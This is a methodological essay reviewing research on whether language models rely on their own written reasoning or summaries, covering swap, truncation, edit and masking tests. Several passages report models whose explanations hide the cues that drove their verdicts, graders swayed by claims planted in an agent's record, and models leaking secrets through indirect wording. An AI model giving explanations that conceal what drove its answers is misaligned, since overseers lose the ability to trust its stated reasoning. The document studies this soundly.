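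The two weights should add up to about 1. If they add up to much less, the mismatch probably has its own effect, such as pushing the model toward a typical score. Fitting the equation separately for close and distant donors is a useful check. If b is about the same for both, the results of random exchanges are easier to trust.

When token probabilities are available, the researcher can also measure how well the donor's summary fits the recipient by computing log p(Mⱼ | xᵢ), the log probability that the model would have written that summary after reading the recipient's answers. If this value is within the range for summaries the model writes for the recipient, the exchange stays within the model's normal behaviour. Long summaries have low probabilities because they contain more tokens, so the researcher should compare summaries of similar length or use the average log probability per token.

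The drawback is that similar people get similar predictions. If two people's usual scores differ by two points, the prediction will move by only two points even if the model relies entirely on the summary. Suppose the predictions vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3. To estimate the average shift with a standard error of 0.1, the researcher needs about 1,800 runs in each condition, such as nine runs for each of 200 people.

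When the donor and recipient have the same answers, exchanging their summaries amounts to resampling a summary from the same input. Exchanges between people with similar but not identical answers extend that test to differences between people.

### Cutting text short and replacing it with filler

Researchers can also remove or damage part of a description, rather than exchange the whole, to see how much of it the model needs. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced several such tests for written reasoning, using a language model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

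In their truncation test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and had the model answer immediately. If the answer stayed the same however early they cut, the rest of the reasoning wasn't needed. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Truncation measures what the model can do with the text so far. Resampling a partial description lets the model finish the text before it answers, so it measures how far the partial text already determines the result.

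A description can affect a prediction without improving it, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the description. In the same study, reasoning raised accuracy on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, by only one point, yet the model's answers depended on the reasoning more there than on any other set except the algebra problems. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a passage, reasoning lowered accuracy by almost five points.

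In the filler test, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning they had collected for each question. Accuracy was no higher than with no reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning didn't come from the extra computation alone. On two sets of questions, accuracy fell slightly when there were many dots, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. If dots change a stress score, the cause could therefore be either the missing summary or the strange text. Ordinary prose that doesn't describe the person, such as a paragraph on the history of questionnaires, is a better filler.

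### Shuffling sentences and words

More recent work with newer models damages the text in finer steps. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, had one model write reasoning for a question, pasted it into a model's context as if that model had written it, and asked for the answer. They used eight combinations of models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, sometimes with the same model in both roles. In one combination, the results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, were:

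| Text before the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49.9% |
| Words in random order | 69.6% |
| Blocks of three words in random order | 78.3% |
| Sentences in random order | 83.5% |
| Original reasoning | 84.2% |

The order of the sentences hardly mattered. Even with the words in random order, the model kept 57% of the improvement from the original reasoning. On hard maths problems, the same combination of models kept about 41%. Keeping blocks of three words intact recovered more than half of the difference between shuffled words and shuffled sentences on MMLU-Pro, while the maths problems sometimes needed blocks of five.

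Wang and Wei tested several simpler explanations. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no improvement, so the words have to come from reasoning about the question. Deleting the sentences that stated the answer made little or no difference. When they replaced words from the correct option with words from a wrong one, accuracy fell further, but the model chose that wrong option only about 6 to 8% of the time. When they removed text starting from the end, accuracy declined gradually, which suggests that the useful text was spread throughout the reasoning.

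These results make it less clear what it means for a model to "follow" its written reasoning. For personality summaries, the same test could show whether a prediction depends on what the sentences mean or only on the words they contain. For example, "often anxious and rarely calm" uses the same words as "often calm and rarely anxious". If the model gives the same stress score after both, it is responding only to the words, and a reader would be wrong to take the sentence as a reason for the score.

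Shuffling words may reduce accuracy less on multiple-choice questions than on most tasks, because a few relevant terms can be enough to identify the right option. Predicting a score from 0 to 40 could depend more on words like "slightly" and on what they modify. Shuffled text is also unnatural, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from its strangeness rather than from the missing word order.

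### Giving the second step only the text

A developer can withhold the input when the model predicts the number, instead of testing whether the model uses its description. The model writes the description in one call, then predicts the number in a separate call that includes only that text. This replaces p(Y | X, M) with p(Y | M), so the input can affect the number only through the description.

*Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind, called SPIN, built to imitate participants in psychology experiments. The first call turns a participant's profile into five trait scores, a set of behavioural tendencies and a short description of how the person makes decisions. A second call takes these and the experimental situation, and writes a mental state that includes,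 for example, a level of trust and the considerations for and against a response. The final call makes the decision from the mental state and the situation, without receiving the profile or the traits.

The profile can therefore affect the decision only through the intermediate text, though the situation can still affect it directly. Deng and colleagues scored how well the system matched published results from human participants, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the mental-state stage lowered the average score by 0.036 to 0.055 across four models, and removing the trait stage lowered it by 0.021 to 0.033. Replacing the fixed format with free prose also lowered the average for every model. These comparisons show that the stages improve the match with human results, but not which parts of the text the final call uses. The final call might use the numbers for trust and risk but not the prose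 beside them. The second call, which writes the mental state, might also have already determined the decision, because its input includes the situation.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) describes a way to impose a similar restriction inside a single model. In one version of the method, for the board game Go, the model reads a position, writes an explanation and then makes a claim about the position. An attention mask, which controls the earlier tokens a model can use, stops the model from using the position directly when it makes the claim, so it can use only the explanation.

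That is weaker than a separate call that receives only the words, because the claim draws on the model's internal states for the explanation's tokens, and those states can carry information about the position that the words don't express. In another of their experiments, they trained a model to explain code. Its explanations described unrelated algorithms, but a simple classifier could recover the correct label from the states for those explanations 98.6% of the time.

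### Ratings computed from a reply

The second step can use a text encoder instead of a language model. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) had models play consumers and write in free text whether they would buy a product. A text encoder then compared each reply with five anchor statements, one for each rating from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"), and the researchers turned the similarities into a probability for each rating. They call this method semantic similarity rating.

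They compared the method with two others, using 57 surveys of personal care products that 9,300 people had answered. In one, the model gave a rating directly, without writing anything else. In the other, a new instance of the model read the reply and rated it. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Method | Correlation with the human averages, as a share of the maximum possible | Similarity to the human distribution (0 to 1) |
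|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 80% | 0.26 |
| New instance rates the reply | 85% | 0.72 |
| Similarity to anchors | 90% | 0.88 |

The first two methods, which are close to the input-only and description-only conditions, gave quite different ratings. When asked directly for a rating, the models usually answered 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. The ratings based on written replies were much closer to the human ones. So a model's direct rating can differ from the one a reader would infer from its written reply. But part of the difference may come from the prompts, because the new instance also received examples of which statements deserve which rating, and without them its ratings also fell in too narrow a range.

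Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, explains the calculation in more detail. Suppose a reply's similarities to the five anchors are 0.80, 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.86. Probabilities proportional to these would all be between 19% and 21%, and the average rating would be about 3, whatever the reply said. Vera Pichardo therefore rescales the similarities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, which gives 0, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 0.6. Calling these s₁ to s₅, the probability of rating i is

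pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)

A small τ concentrates the probability on the closest anchor. With τ = 0.15, the value that worked best in the study, the fourth anchor gets 90% of the probability and the average rating is 4.0.

In a pilot with 17 cases, anchors in everyday language matched the expected ratings 29 percentage points more often than anchors in formal survey language, a difference of about five cases. On a larger set of 69 cases, the method gave exactly the expected rating about two-thirds of the time. When Claude and GPT-4o rated the same kind of text, they did so 87% and 83% of the time, respectively.

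Vera Pichardo still prefers the anchors because she worries that a model can't rate its own text impartially. The evidence is mixed. The errors in Claude's ratings of text by Claude varied only a quarter as much as the errors of the anchor method, but GPT-4o's ratings of the same text showed nearly the same pattern. The smaller variation may reflect better accuracy, and it doesn't seem to depend on the rater having written the text.

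If either kind of rater receives only the reply and nothing else about the case, the number must depend on the reply, but it may not depend on the reasons in the reply. For example, "I'd definitely buy this, because my skin is dry and the price is fair" opens with a verdict, and the anchors are mostly verdicts too, so the rating could come from the verdict alone. Deleting the verdict and computing the rating again would show whether the reasons contributed anything.

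## Editing the description when the right new answer is known

Editing only one part of a description is more precise than exchanging whole summaries. The researcher keeps the input X, edits the description M, has the model give the number again, and compares the new number with the one the edited text implies. In some tasks, a fixed rule turns the description into the answer, so every edit has one right new answer. Personality summaries have no such rule, so nobody can say exactly what stress score an edited one implies.

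### Grades that follow from a checklist

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested twelve open models on four tasks of this kind. In RiceChem, the task most like predicting a score, a model grades a student's answer to a chemistry question. The model marks each of six to eight rubric items true or false, then gives a grade equal to the number of true items. The student's answer is X, the completed checklist is M and the grade is Y. The rule C counts the true items, so C(M) is the grade the checklist implies.

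In one example, Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of the seven to false. They kept the original question and student's answer in the prompt, put the edited checklist at the start of the model's reply, and had the model write only the grade. It wrote 6, as the edited checklist implies.

In AVeriTeC, a fact-checking task, the model answers yes/no questions about a claim and then decides whether the evidence supports or refutes it. In TabFact, it writes a query that checks a statement against a table, then gives the query's result. In CRUXEval, it traces the variables in a short Python function line by line, then gives the output. For example, a function might add 1 to its input to get y and return twice y. With an input of 3, y is 4 and the output is 8. If the researcher changes the 4 in the trace to 7, the output should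 be 14.

Somov and colleagues use two main measures:

F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ\*) = yᵢ\*]

Here mᵢ and yᵢ are the model's own description and answer for case i, and mᵢ\* and yᵢ\* are the edited description and the new answer. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. F_ID is therefore the share of cases in which the answer agrees with the description before any edit. F_Strong is the share in which they agree both before and after. Some of the results were:

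| Model and task | Agrees before the edit | Agrees after the edit | Agrees both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B, chemistry grades | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Qwen-3 32B, chemistry grades | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2 2B, chemistry grades | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Falcon-3 3B, fact-checking | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-3 14B, fact-checking | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, code traces | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
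| Qwen3-235B, code traces | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Averaged over the twelve models, the gap between F_ID and F_Strong was 18 points for chemistry grades, 24 for fact-checking, 24 for code traces and 7 for tables. Somov and colleagues conclude that models treat these descriptions as "influential context rather than stable causal mediators".

The gap is a poor measure of this, because it would appear even if a model always relied on its checklist but sometimes miscounted. Suppose the model counts correctly with probability p, and its mistakes before and after the edit are independent. Then F_ID is p and F_Strong is p², so the gap is p − p². Applying this formula to each model's F_ID for chemistry grades gives an average gap of 19 points, close to the observed 18, so miscounting could account for the whole gap.

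Miscounting can't explain the result for Qwen3-235B on code traces. The formula never gives a gap above 25 points, and the gap here was 58. An edited trace is also no harder to calculate from than the original, so agreement should have stayed near 0.74, but it fell to 0.17. The function and its input were still in the prompt, and a strong model can work out a short function's output from those. Because the edit made the trace false, a model that does this gives the true output instead of the one the trace implies. The test correctly counts this as a failure to follow the description, but a user who wanted the right answer would prefer it.

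A more useful measure is F_Strong divided by F_ID, the share of initially consistent cases that stayed consistent after the edit. It was 91% for Llama-3.1 70B on chemistry grades and 22% for Qwen3-235B on code traces. The ratio also shows why the small gap for tables is misleading. Gemma-2 2B's gap there was only 2 points, but its answer agreed with its own query in only 4% of cases before the edit, and half of those failed afterward.

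### Corrupting and correcting edits

The researchers corrupted the model's description when it was right and replaced it with the correct one when it was wrong. Most models followed corrupting edits more often than correcting ones. The difference was clearest for chemistry grades and tables, and smallest for fact-checking. A teacher who corrects a model's grading checklist may therefore find that the grade doesn't change to match.

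Somov and colleagues infer that models are easier to disrupt than to repair, but the two kinds of edit involve different cases. A correction is possible only if the model got the description wrong, which probably happens more often on hard cases. A correction may also change more items than a corruption, which can change just one. A fairer comparison would give the model both the correct checklist and a corrupted one for every student's answer, regardless of which one its own checklist was closer to.

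Their example of a successful correction also shows why it is useful to check whether the grade matches the checklist before editing the checklist. Qwen-3 8B marked four items true but gave a grade of 6, which didn't match. (The paper treats 6 as the grade this checklist supports, apparently by mistake.) When the researchers substituted the correct checklist, which had two true items, the model gave the matching grade of 2.

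### Letting a tool do the calculation

For eight of the models, Somov and colleagues also moved the final calculation to a tool. The model passed its checklist to the tool, which applied the rule, and the tool's result counted as the model's answer. To follow an edit, the model only had to copy the edited checklist into the tool call. The gap then fell below 3 points for most combinations of model and task. Two small models still had large gaps on chemistry grades, 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B. The size of the improvement in fact-checking is uncertain, because the gap without the tool for Qwen-3 1.7B is 62 points in this part of the study and 17 in the main results.

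The improvement has two possible explanations. The models may have worked from the description but failed to calculate the answer, or they may have bypassed the description and answered from the input. Somov and colleagues favour the first explanation overall, calling the gap "largely computational", but favour the second for code traces. The tool can't distinguish the two explanations, because it removes both the need to calculate and the opportunity to answer from the input.

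Two checks can help distinguish a model that ignores the edit from one that miscounts. First, the researcher can show the model only the edited checklist and ask for the grade. If it counts correctly there, an inability to count doesn't explain its failures when it can also see the student's answer. Second, the researcher can look at the wrong answers. If an edit changes the implied grade from 7 to 4, a model that still gives 7 has probably ignored the edit, while one that gives 5 has probably miscounted.

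Using a tool, like giving a second call only the text, also forces the answer to come from the description. This can make the answers worse. Average accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.50 in fact-checking, from 0.49 to 0.28 on tables and from 0.40 to 0.30 on code, and barely changed for chemistry grades. In fact-checking, models that gave a verdict without a checklist averaged 0.82. The models' checklists were evidently less reliable than their direct judgements, so relying on the checklists more strictly lowered accuracy.

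### Stronger instructions and preference training

Models may ignore an edit because nobody has told them which source to trust. Somov and colleagues therefore told the models that someone might have altered the checklist and that they should follow it anyway. In the strongest version, they told the models to follow it even against common sense. On average, this raised F_Strong by only about 3 points for chemistry grades and 6 for fact-checking.

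Results varied widely around the averages. In fact-checking, three models with 14 to 70 billion parameters improved by 16 to 26 points, while Qwen-3 8B fell by 10. Qwen3-235B fell from 0.10 to 0.01, but its accuracy also fell to zero. Since the question had only two possible answers, the model had probably stopped answering in the expected format, so its result is weak evidence about whether it used the checklist.

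The researchers also trained two models on pairs of responses to edited descriptions, rewarding the response that followed the edit over the one that kept the original answer. On chemistry grades, this raised F_Strong for Qwen-3 8B from 0.52 to 0.73. The model had mostly become better at counting, since F_ID rose from 0.63 to 0.86 while the share of initially consistent cases that stayed consistent after the edit hardly changed (83% before training, 85% after).

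In fact-checking, the same training raised that model's accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and its agreement with its own checklist from 0.72 to 0.93. F_Strong went from 0.31 to 0.29, so changing the checklist was no more likely to change the verdict than before training. A researcher who measured only agreement would have wrongly concluded that the training made the model use its checklist more.

### What the front-door criterion requires

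Somov and colleagues describe their setup as an instance of the front-door criterion, a set of conditions from causal inference. If they hold, a researcher can use a mediator to estimate the effect of X on Y from observational data, even if X and Y have an unmeasured common cause. Javidian and Valtorta, in *An Illustrated Proof of Front-Door Adjustment Theorem*, give the three conditions, where a back-door path is a route that starts with an arrow into the first variable, such as one through a common cause:

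1. The mediator intercepts every directed path from X to Y.
2. No unblocked back-door path connects X and the mediator.
3. X blocks every back-door path from the mediator to Y.

The first condition fails whenever the model can still see the input when it answers, as it could here. The result for Qwen3-235B on code is what we would expect if the input affected the answer directly, without going through the checklist. The condition would hold if the answer came from a separate call that received only the checklist.

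The edits are still valid, because a researcher who sets the description directly doesn't need the criterion to find out what the description does. But even if the model follows every edit, that doesn't show that the whole effect of the input passes through the description. Checking this requires measuring the input's direct effect too, as *Making Reasoning Matter* did with questions that GPT-4 had altered, for example by replacing "Vulcan" with "Neptune".

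### Edits to free text

No rule gives the stress score for "an anxious person who avoids crowds", but a researcher can still predict whether an edit should raise or lower it. A graded edit makes several versions of one statement, such as "rarely worries", "sometimes worries", "often worries" and "constantly worries". If the model uses the summary as it appears to, the average score should rise from each version to the next. If the edits made no difference, the four averages would fall in that order by chance one time in 24. If the score jumps at "constantly" but is flat across the other versions, the model may be responding to an extreme word more than to the amount of worry.

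The edit should not change any sentence about the likely score, since that would only test for answer leakage. The edited summary should also be consistent. Changing "often worries" to "rarely worries" in one sentence but leaving "is troubled by small problems" in the next tests how the model handles a contradiction.

To judge whether a shift is large, the researcher needs to know how much the score moves when the meaning stays the same. Rerunning the same text shows the effect of sampling, and paraphrasing it shows the effect of wording. Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, used both. They gave a model the evidence for a question, a proposed answer and a rationale, and asked whether the answer was supported. They varied only the rationale, across 400 questions from three datasets. Rerunning the model changed 1.5% of its judgements, and paraphrasing the rationale changed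 1% to 4%. Swapping a name or date, or making the rationale point to another answer, changed 34% to 55% of judgements.

Those effects were large partly because the prompt also asked the model to check the rationale. Without that instruction, corrupted rationales changed 10% to 22% of judgements, and paraphrases changed 0% to 2.5%. When Zhang and Wu asked about the answer and the rationale separately on one dataset, the model still considered the answer supported in at least 84% of the corrupted cases, but considered the rationale faithful in only about 12%. A prompt for a stress score should therefore ask about the person without inviting the model to review the summary. The effect also depends on the model, since corrupted rationales changed only 2% to 8% of judgements when DeepSeek-R1 was the judge.

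Researchers have to check the paraphrases too. When Zhang and Wu had 50 of their paraphrases checked by hand, only 36 fully preserved the meaning. Removing the seven worst reduced the effect of paraphrasing in that sample from 2% to zero.

A paraphrase can change a model's answer even when it keeps the right meaning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered the reasoning of nine models partway through problems that all nine could solve, then let them continue. The models usually recovered, even from a false step. But paraphrasing the reasoning removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", and accuracy fell. A sensible precaution is to put the original and edited summaries through the same rewriting process, so that any difference between the results comes from the edited statement. Because the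 models usually recovered, it also makes sense to have the model give the number immediately after the edited text, before it can write anything that undoes the edit.

### Working out how far the score should move

Paraphrases show what no change in meaning looks like. The opposite benchmark is the shift in a description-only run, which is what the edit is worth when the model has nothing else to go on. In an invented example, the average predictions for one person are:

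| Text | With the twenty answers | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 20 | 17 |
| Paraphrase | 21 | not run |
| Edited summary | 26 | 26 |

Editing the description moves the score by 6 points, compared with 1 point for paraphrasing it. The score moves by 9 points in the description-only run, which gives the expected shift. The edit therefore has a much larger effect than the wording and produces about two-thirds (6/9) of the expected shift.

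Subtracting the paraphrase's 1 point makes sense only if paraphrases reliably raise the score by that much and the edit involved the same kind of rewriting. The change in content then accounts for 5 points, and the same correction reduces the description-only run from 9 points to 8, so the ratio is 5/8, or about 63%. If paraphrases raise the score as often as they lower it, and 1 point is their typical effect in either direction, there is nothing to subtract.

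If predictions have a standard deviation of 3, 100 runs of each version are enough to detect all three shifts, because the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 0.4. To make a claim about the model in general, the researcher should repeat this with many people and several edits, then divide the average shift with the answers by the average shift without them. Averaging the separate ratios would give too much weight to edits whose expected shift is close to zero.

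The ratio measures how much the model depends on the text, whether or not it should. A ratio below 1 isn't necessarily a flaw in the model, since an ideal predictor that had the answers would ignore the edit.

When a model's token probabilities are available, an edit's effect can be measured even if the answer stays the same. Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, replaced one step of a model's reasoning with an irrelevant fact, had the model write the rest again, and recorded how far the log probability of the original answer fell:

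s = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r\*)

Here q is the question, a is the original answer, r is the original reasoning and r\* is the reasoning after the replacement. A score of 1 means the original answer became about 2.7 times less likely. Across three models, the average score was between 0.58 and 1.16 on school maths problems, but below 0.1 on yes/no questions that require combining facts.

Swaroop and colleagues then trained the models on reasoning that the replacements had disrupted, which raised the scores on every task. They report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 50% to 41%, a larger drop than their error margins suggest would occur by chance. Their measure is less informative for a stress score than the average shift, because it shows only that the old number became less likely, not which number replaced it.

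Even with free text, the right new number is known for one change, reversing the scale. If 40 now means the least stress and 0 the most, a prediction of 27 should become 13. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) did this with model graders, renumbering the levels of a rubric while keeping their definitions, and compared the converted scores with those from an ordinary rerun. Across 35 combinations of grader and benchmark, the renumbering affected every grader to some extent. Reversing the scale edits the instructions, not the description, but it can show that part of a score comes from a habit of choosing certain numbers.

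### Whether an edit changes what it measures

A model might use its own text in normal runs but rely on it less once someone has altered it. Kang, Musker and colleagues found evidence of this in *Schrödinger's CoT* (2026). They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in written steps, then changed a digit partway through. For example, where the model had written "511 + 30 =", they changed 511 to 611. If the model used the edited text, it should continue with 641, not 541.

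Averaged over five steps, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum, it wrote the original sum about half the time. When Kang and colleagues let it continue freely, it pointed out and corrected the error in 44 of 60 hand-labelled cases. It had often detected the edit, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem that the model often bypasses its written steps.

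The researchers then examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much a model draws on each earlier token. In one of the addition steps, the model followed the edit 21.1% of the time. When they fixed the attention pattern to one recorded from unedited runs on other problems, the rate rose to 73.3%. With patterns from edited runs, it was 14.7%, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the increase. The model apparently draws on the earlier sum in normal runs but attends to it less when the sum looks wrong.

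A stress score could behave the same way if the edit contradicts the answers, as it could with a badly matched summary in an exchange test.

One reply is that models seldom notice edits. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the reasoning traces they gave to four open models and asked the models which ones had changed. The models' accuracy was only modestly above 50%, and often not significantly above it, even when the second half of the reasoning was missing. When the models weren't warned that edits were possible, their accuracy was at chance.

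This makes it less likely that a model recognizes the experiment and adjusts its answer on purpose. It doesn't fully answer Kang and colleagues, because a model could shift its attention without being able to report an edit. The better reply is that a model can check a wrong sum against the numbers beside it, but usually has no similar way to check whether "sometimes worries" was changed to "often worries". Napa and colleagues found a similar difference between types of edit. When told that a step had changed, models located an inserted irrelevant step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions, but a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time.

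Small, plausible edits should therefore distort the result less. Researchers can also compare the edits with within-input resampling, which uses only text the model wrote. If the same increase in described worry raises the score by about the same amount with both methods, the edits probably haven't changed the mechanism much.

The distortion that Kang and colleagues found also has a known direction. If models discount edited text, a clear effect is safe to report as a minimum, but a null result is hard to interpret. The minimum isn't guaranteed, though, as Kang and colleagues cite work in which an intervention created an effect by activating a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

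### Cues planted for model graders

Researchers can also add something to the input that should have no effect, such as a false author label on a text. The correct answer then stays the same. If the model's answer changes, its explanation should at least mention the label.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* labelled one of two texts as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual answers, the swap shifted GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first text by 30 percentage points, and its explanations never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B shifted by 32 points and mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations. On creative writing, Qwen3-235B shifted by 29 points but mentioned the dates in only 5% of its explanations. The largest shift was 71 points, for Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing, and its explanations didn't mention the dates either.

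Explanations can also change to fit a cue. *Faithful or Fabricated?* added redundant text to one of two equivalent summaries. Between 30% and 55% of the graders' explanations echoed the cue, for example by praising detail. When the prompt told graders to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the figure rose to between 48% and 70%. It was lowest, at 15% to 26%, when graders had to write notes with quotations on each criterion and then score the summaries using only those notes.

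In the first two conditions, graders gave the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced it. When graders wrote notes first, the notes could affect the verdict. These graders also changed their verdicts less often when the researchers showed them false labels and then corrected the labels, in 5% to 22% of cases compared with 76% to 85% for graders who gave a direct verdict. Some of that stability may come from ties, since graders with notes called 82% to 94% of the equivalent pairs a tie when they saw no labels. The researchers did not edit the notes to test whether the scores depended on them.

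The effect of planted text depends on its wording and position. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) inserted claims into the material that model graders read when assessing an AI agent's work. Stating that there was a fault shifted the verdict far more than asking the grader to check for one. On four of five datasets, claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than claims of success did. The same claim had about half as much effect in the middle of the agent's record as in the instructions or in a final message from the user. An edited summary should therefore stay where the model wrote the original, because pasting it into the user's message could make it seem more influential than in a normal run.

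## Finding which property of the description moves the number

Even if swapping or editing summaries reliably changes a model's stress scores, the model may be using only a phrase that leaks the answer, such as "probably in the high twenties".

Three kinds of content could be moving the number:

- Explicit numbers, such as "27 out of 40" or "the high twenties".
- Verbal grades, such as "severely stressed", which place the person on the scale without a number.
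- Descriptive content, such as "lies awake thinking about unfinished work".

A phrase is a grade if it names the quantity the model has to predict and indicates how much of it the person has. For example, "very anxious" is a grade when the model predicts an anxiety score, but descriptive content when it predicts a stress score.

### Masking each kind of content

The researcher starts with two summaries of the same person, one that usually leads to a high score and one that usually leads to a low score. The twenty answers stay in place. The researcher then masks the same kind of content in both summaries and measures the gap between the average predictions. Masked text looks odd and may push every prediction up or down, but a push that affects both summaries equally cancels out in the gap. In an invented example, the results are:

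| What remains in the summaries | High summary | Low summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| Everything except numbers | 28 | 21 | 7 |
| Descriptive content only | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| Numbers and grades only | 27 | 20 | 7 |

Masking the numbers narrows the eight-point gap by only one point, but the numbers could still matter, because grades such as "severely stressed" give the model much the same information. Masking both the numbers and the grades narrows the gap by six points, and the numbers and grades on their own produce a gap of seven. Answer leakage therefore accounts for six or seven of the eight points, which leaves one or two for the descriptive content. The two estimates differ because the kinds of content partly overlap.

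Deleting a phrase and rewording the sentence so that it still reads naturally is usually better than inserting a placeholder, because a placeholder signals that something is missing. As a control, the researcher can delete an equally long phrase that has nothing to do with stress. Deleting only the final verdict, as the R3LM system does with its rationales, leaves in any number or grade that appears earlier in the text.

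### What masking did to mathematical reasoning

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, ran masking tests on reasoning by GPT-OSS-120B. They used 30 competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, with ten pieces of reasoning for each problem. They masked part of the reasoning, gave the masked version back to the model, and added "Thus, the answer is" so that the model had to answer immediately.

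| What they masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.3% |
| The correct answer, wherever it appeared | 73.3% |
| All digits, including the answer | 0% |
| All letters | 96.0% |
| All letters and the correct answer | 68.1% |

The 18-point drop from masking the answer is a lower bound on how often the model relied on it. One example's reasoning contains "21+49 = 70". With the 70 masked, the model can still add 21 and 49, but it may well have copied the 70 when it was visible.

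Replacing the answer with a wrong one would help to settle this. Chen and colleagues ran a weaker test, in which they inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." up to three times as often as the true answer appeared. Accuracy stayed at 91.3%, so the model doesn't simply output the number that appears most often. But the true answer was still present, next to its working, so the test can't show what the model would do if a false answer replaced it.

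Masking all the digits removes the working along with the answer, so the fall to zero doesn't measure answer leakage. The model got 4% of the problems right with no reasoning, which suggests that the masks themselves did some harm.

Personality summaries consist mostly of words, so masking the letters would leave almost nothing. Chen and colleagues caution that their findings about which content matters come mainly from mathematics. They masked the correct answer. A test of stress scores can still use their method, but it should mask the number the model predicted, whether or not that number is right.

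### Numbers inside embeddings

If a researcher embeds summaries without masking the predictions stated in them, a component of the embeddings could correlate with the predictions because it carries the digits, and the researcher might mistake it for a psychological trait such as "calm to anxious". *Language Models Do Not Embed Numbers Continuously* (Davies, Nzoyem and colleagues, 2025) tested how well linear regression could recover bare numbers from their embeddings, using seven encoders from OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI. For decimals between 0 and 1, R² was at least 0.95 with every encoder, even at twenty decimal places. It was sometimes lower for other numbers, falling to 0.48 for Google's encoder on large positive and negative integers.

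Embeddings capture numbers less well when the numbers are inside sentences. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, embedded questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" along with two answers, one giving a 20% stake and one a 5% stake. Across 13 encoders, the right answer was closer to the question only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. In another test, sentences that differed only by one unit in the size of a shareholding had almost identical embeddings.

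These findings are compatible because closeness depends on the whole embedding, which the sentence's topic dominates, while a regression can pick out a small difference along one direction. Even for the bare decimals, the first principal component explained at most 36% of the variance.

The risk therefore depends on the kind of probe. It is lower for a probe that uses the leading principal components, because in full-length summaries these are unlikely to be mainly about digits. It is higher for ridge regression and partial least squares, which can use a direction with little variance if it predicts Y. Verbal grades are a risk for all three methods, since encoders respond strongly to wording. A quick check is to change only the stated number in fifty summaries, for instance from 12 to 35, then embed them again and run the fitted probe. If its predictions rise, the probe is using the digits.

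### What masking leaves behind

Even after every number and grade is removed from a description, the remaining words may depend on a number that the model computed but never wrote. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and told them to write a short story without mentioning it or hinting at it. A second copy of the model then saw two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the story that matched a given word. Although no story contained its secret word, the second copy chose correctly between 70% and 79% of the time for four of the five main models, compared with 50% by chance. One story with the secret word "violin" described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant".

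Stricter instructions didn't solve the problem. When Holtzman and West told the writers to avoid anything associated with the secret word, readers of four of the five models' stories did much worse than chance, choosing correctly only 9% to 27% of the time. The writers had avoided the word so thoroughly that the other story looked like a better match. When the secret word was "patience", one model wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and drives too fast. A model told not to reveal how stressed someone is might similarly write oddly calm summaries of stressed people, and calm wording would predict a high score.

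Personality summaries may leak less than stories because they offer fewer free choices. Short jokes didn't leak, and five-paragraph essays clearly leaked for only one of the five models. The secrets were words, not numbers, so the size of the effect on a stress score is unknown.

A better safeguard is to hide the stress questionnaire until the model has written its summary, as in tests of sufficiency, so that the model can't fit the wording to a score. But the summaries will differ from those it writes when it knows the task, so this test shows whether a summary's content can change the predicted number, not whether it normally does.

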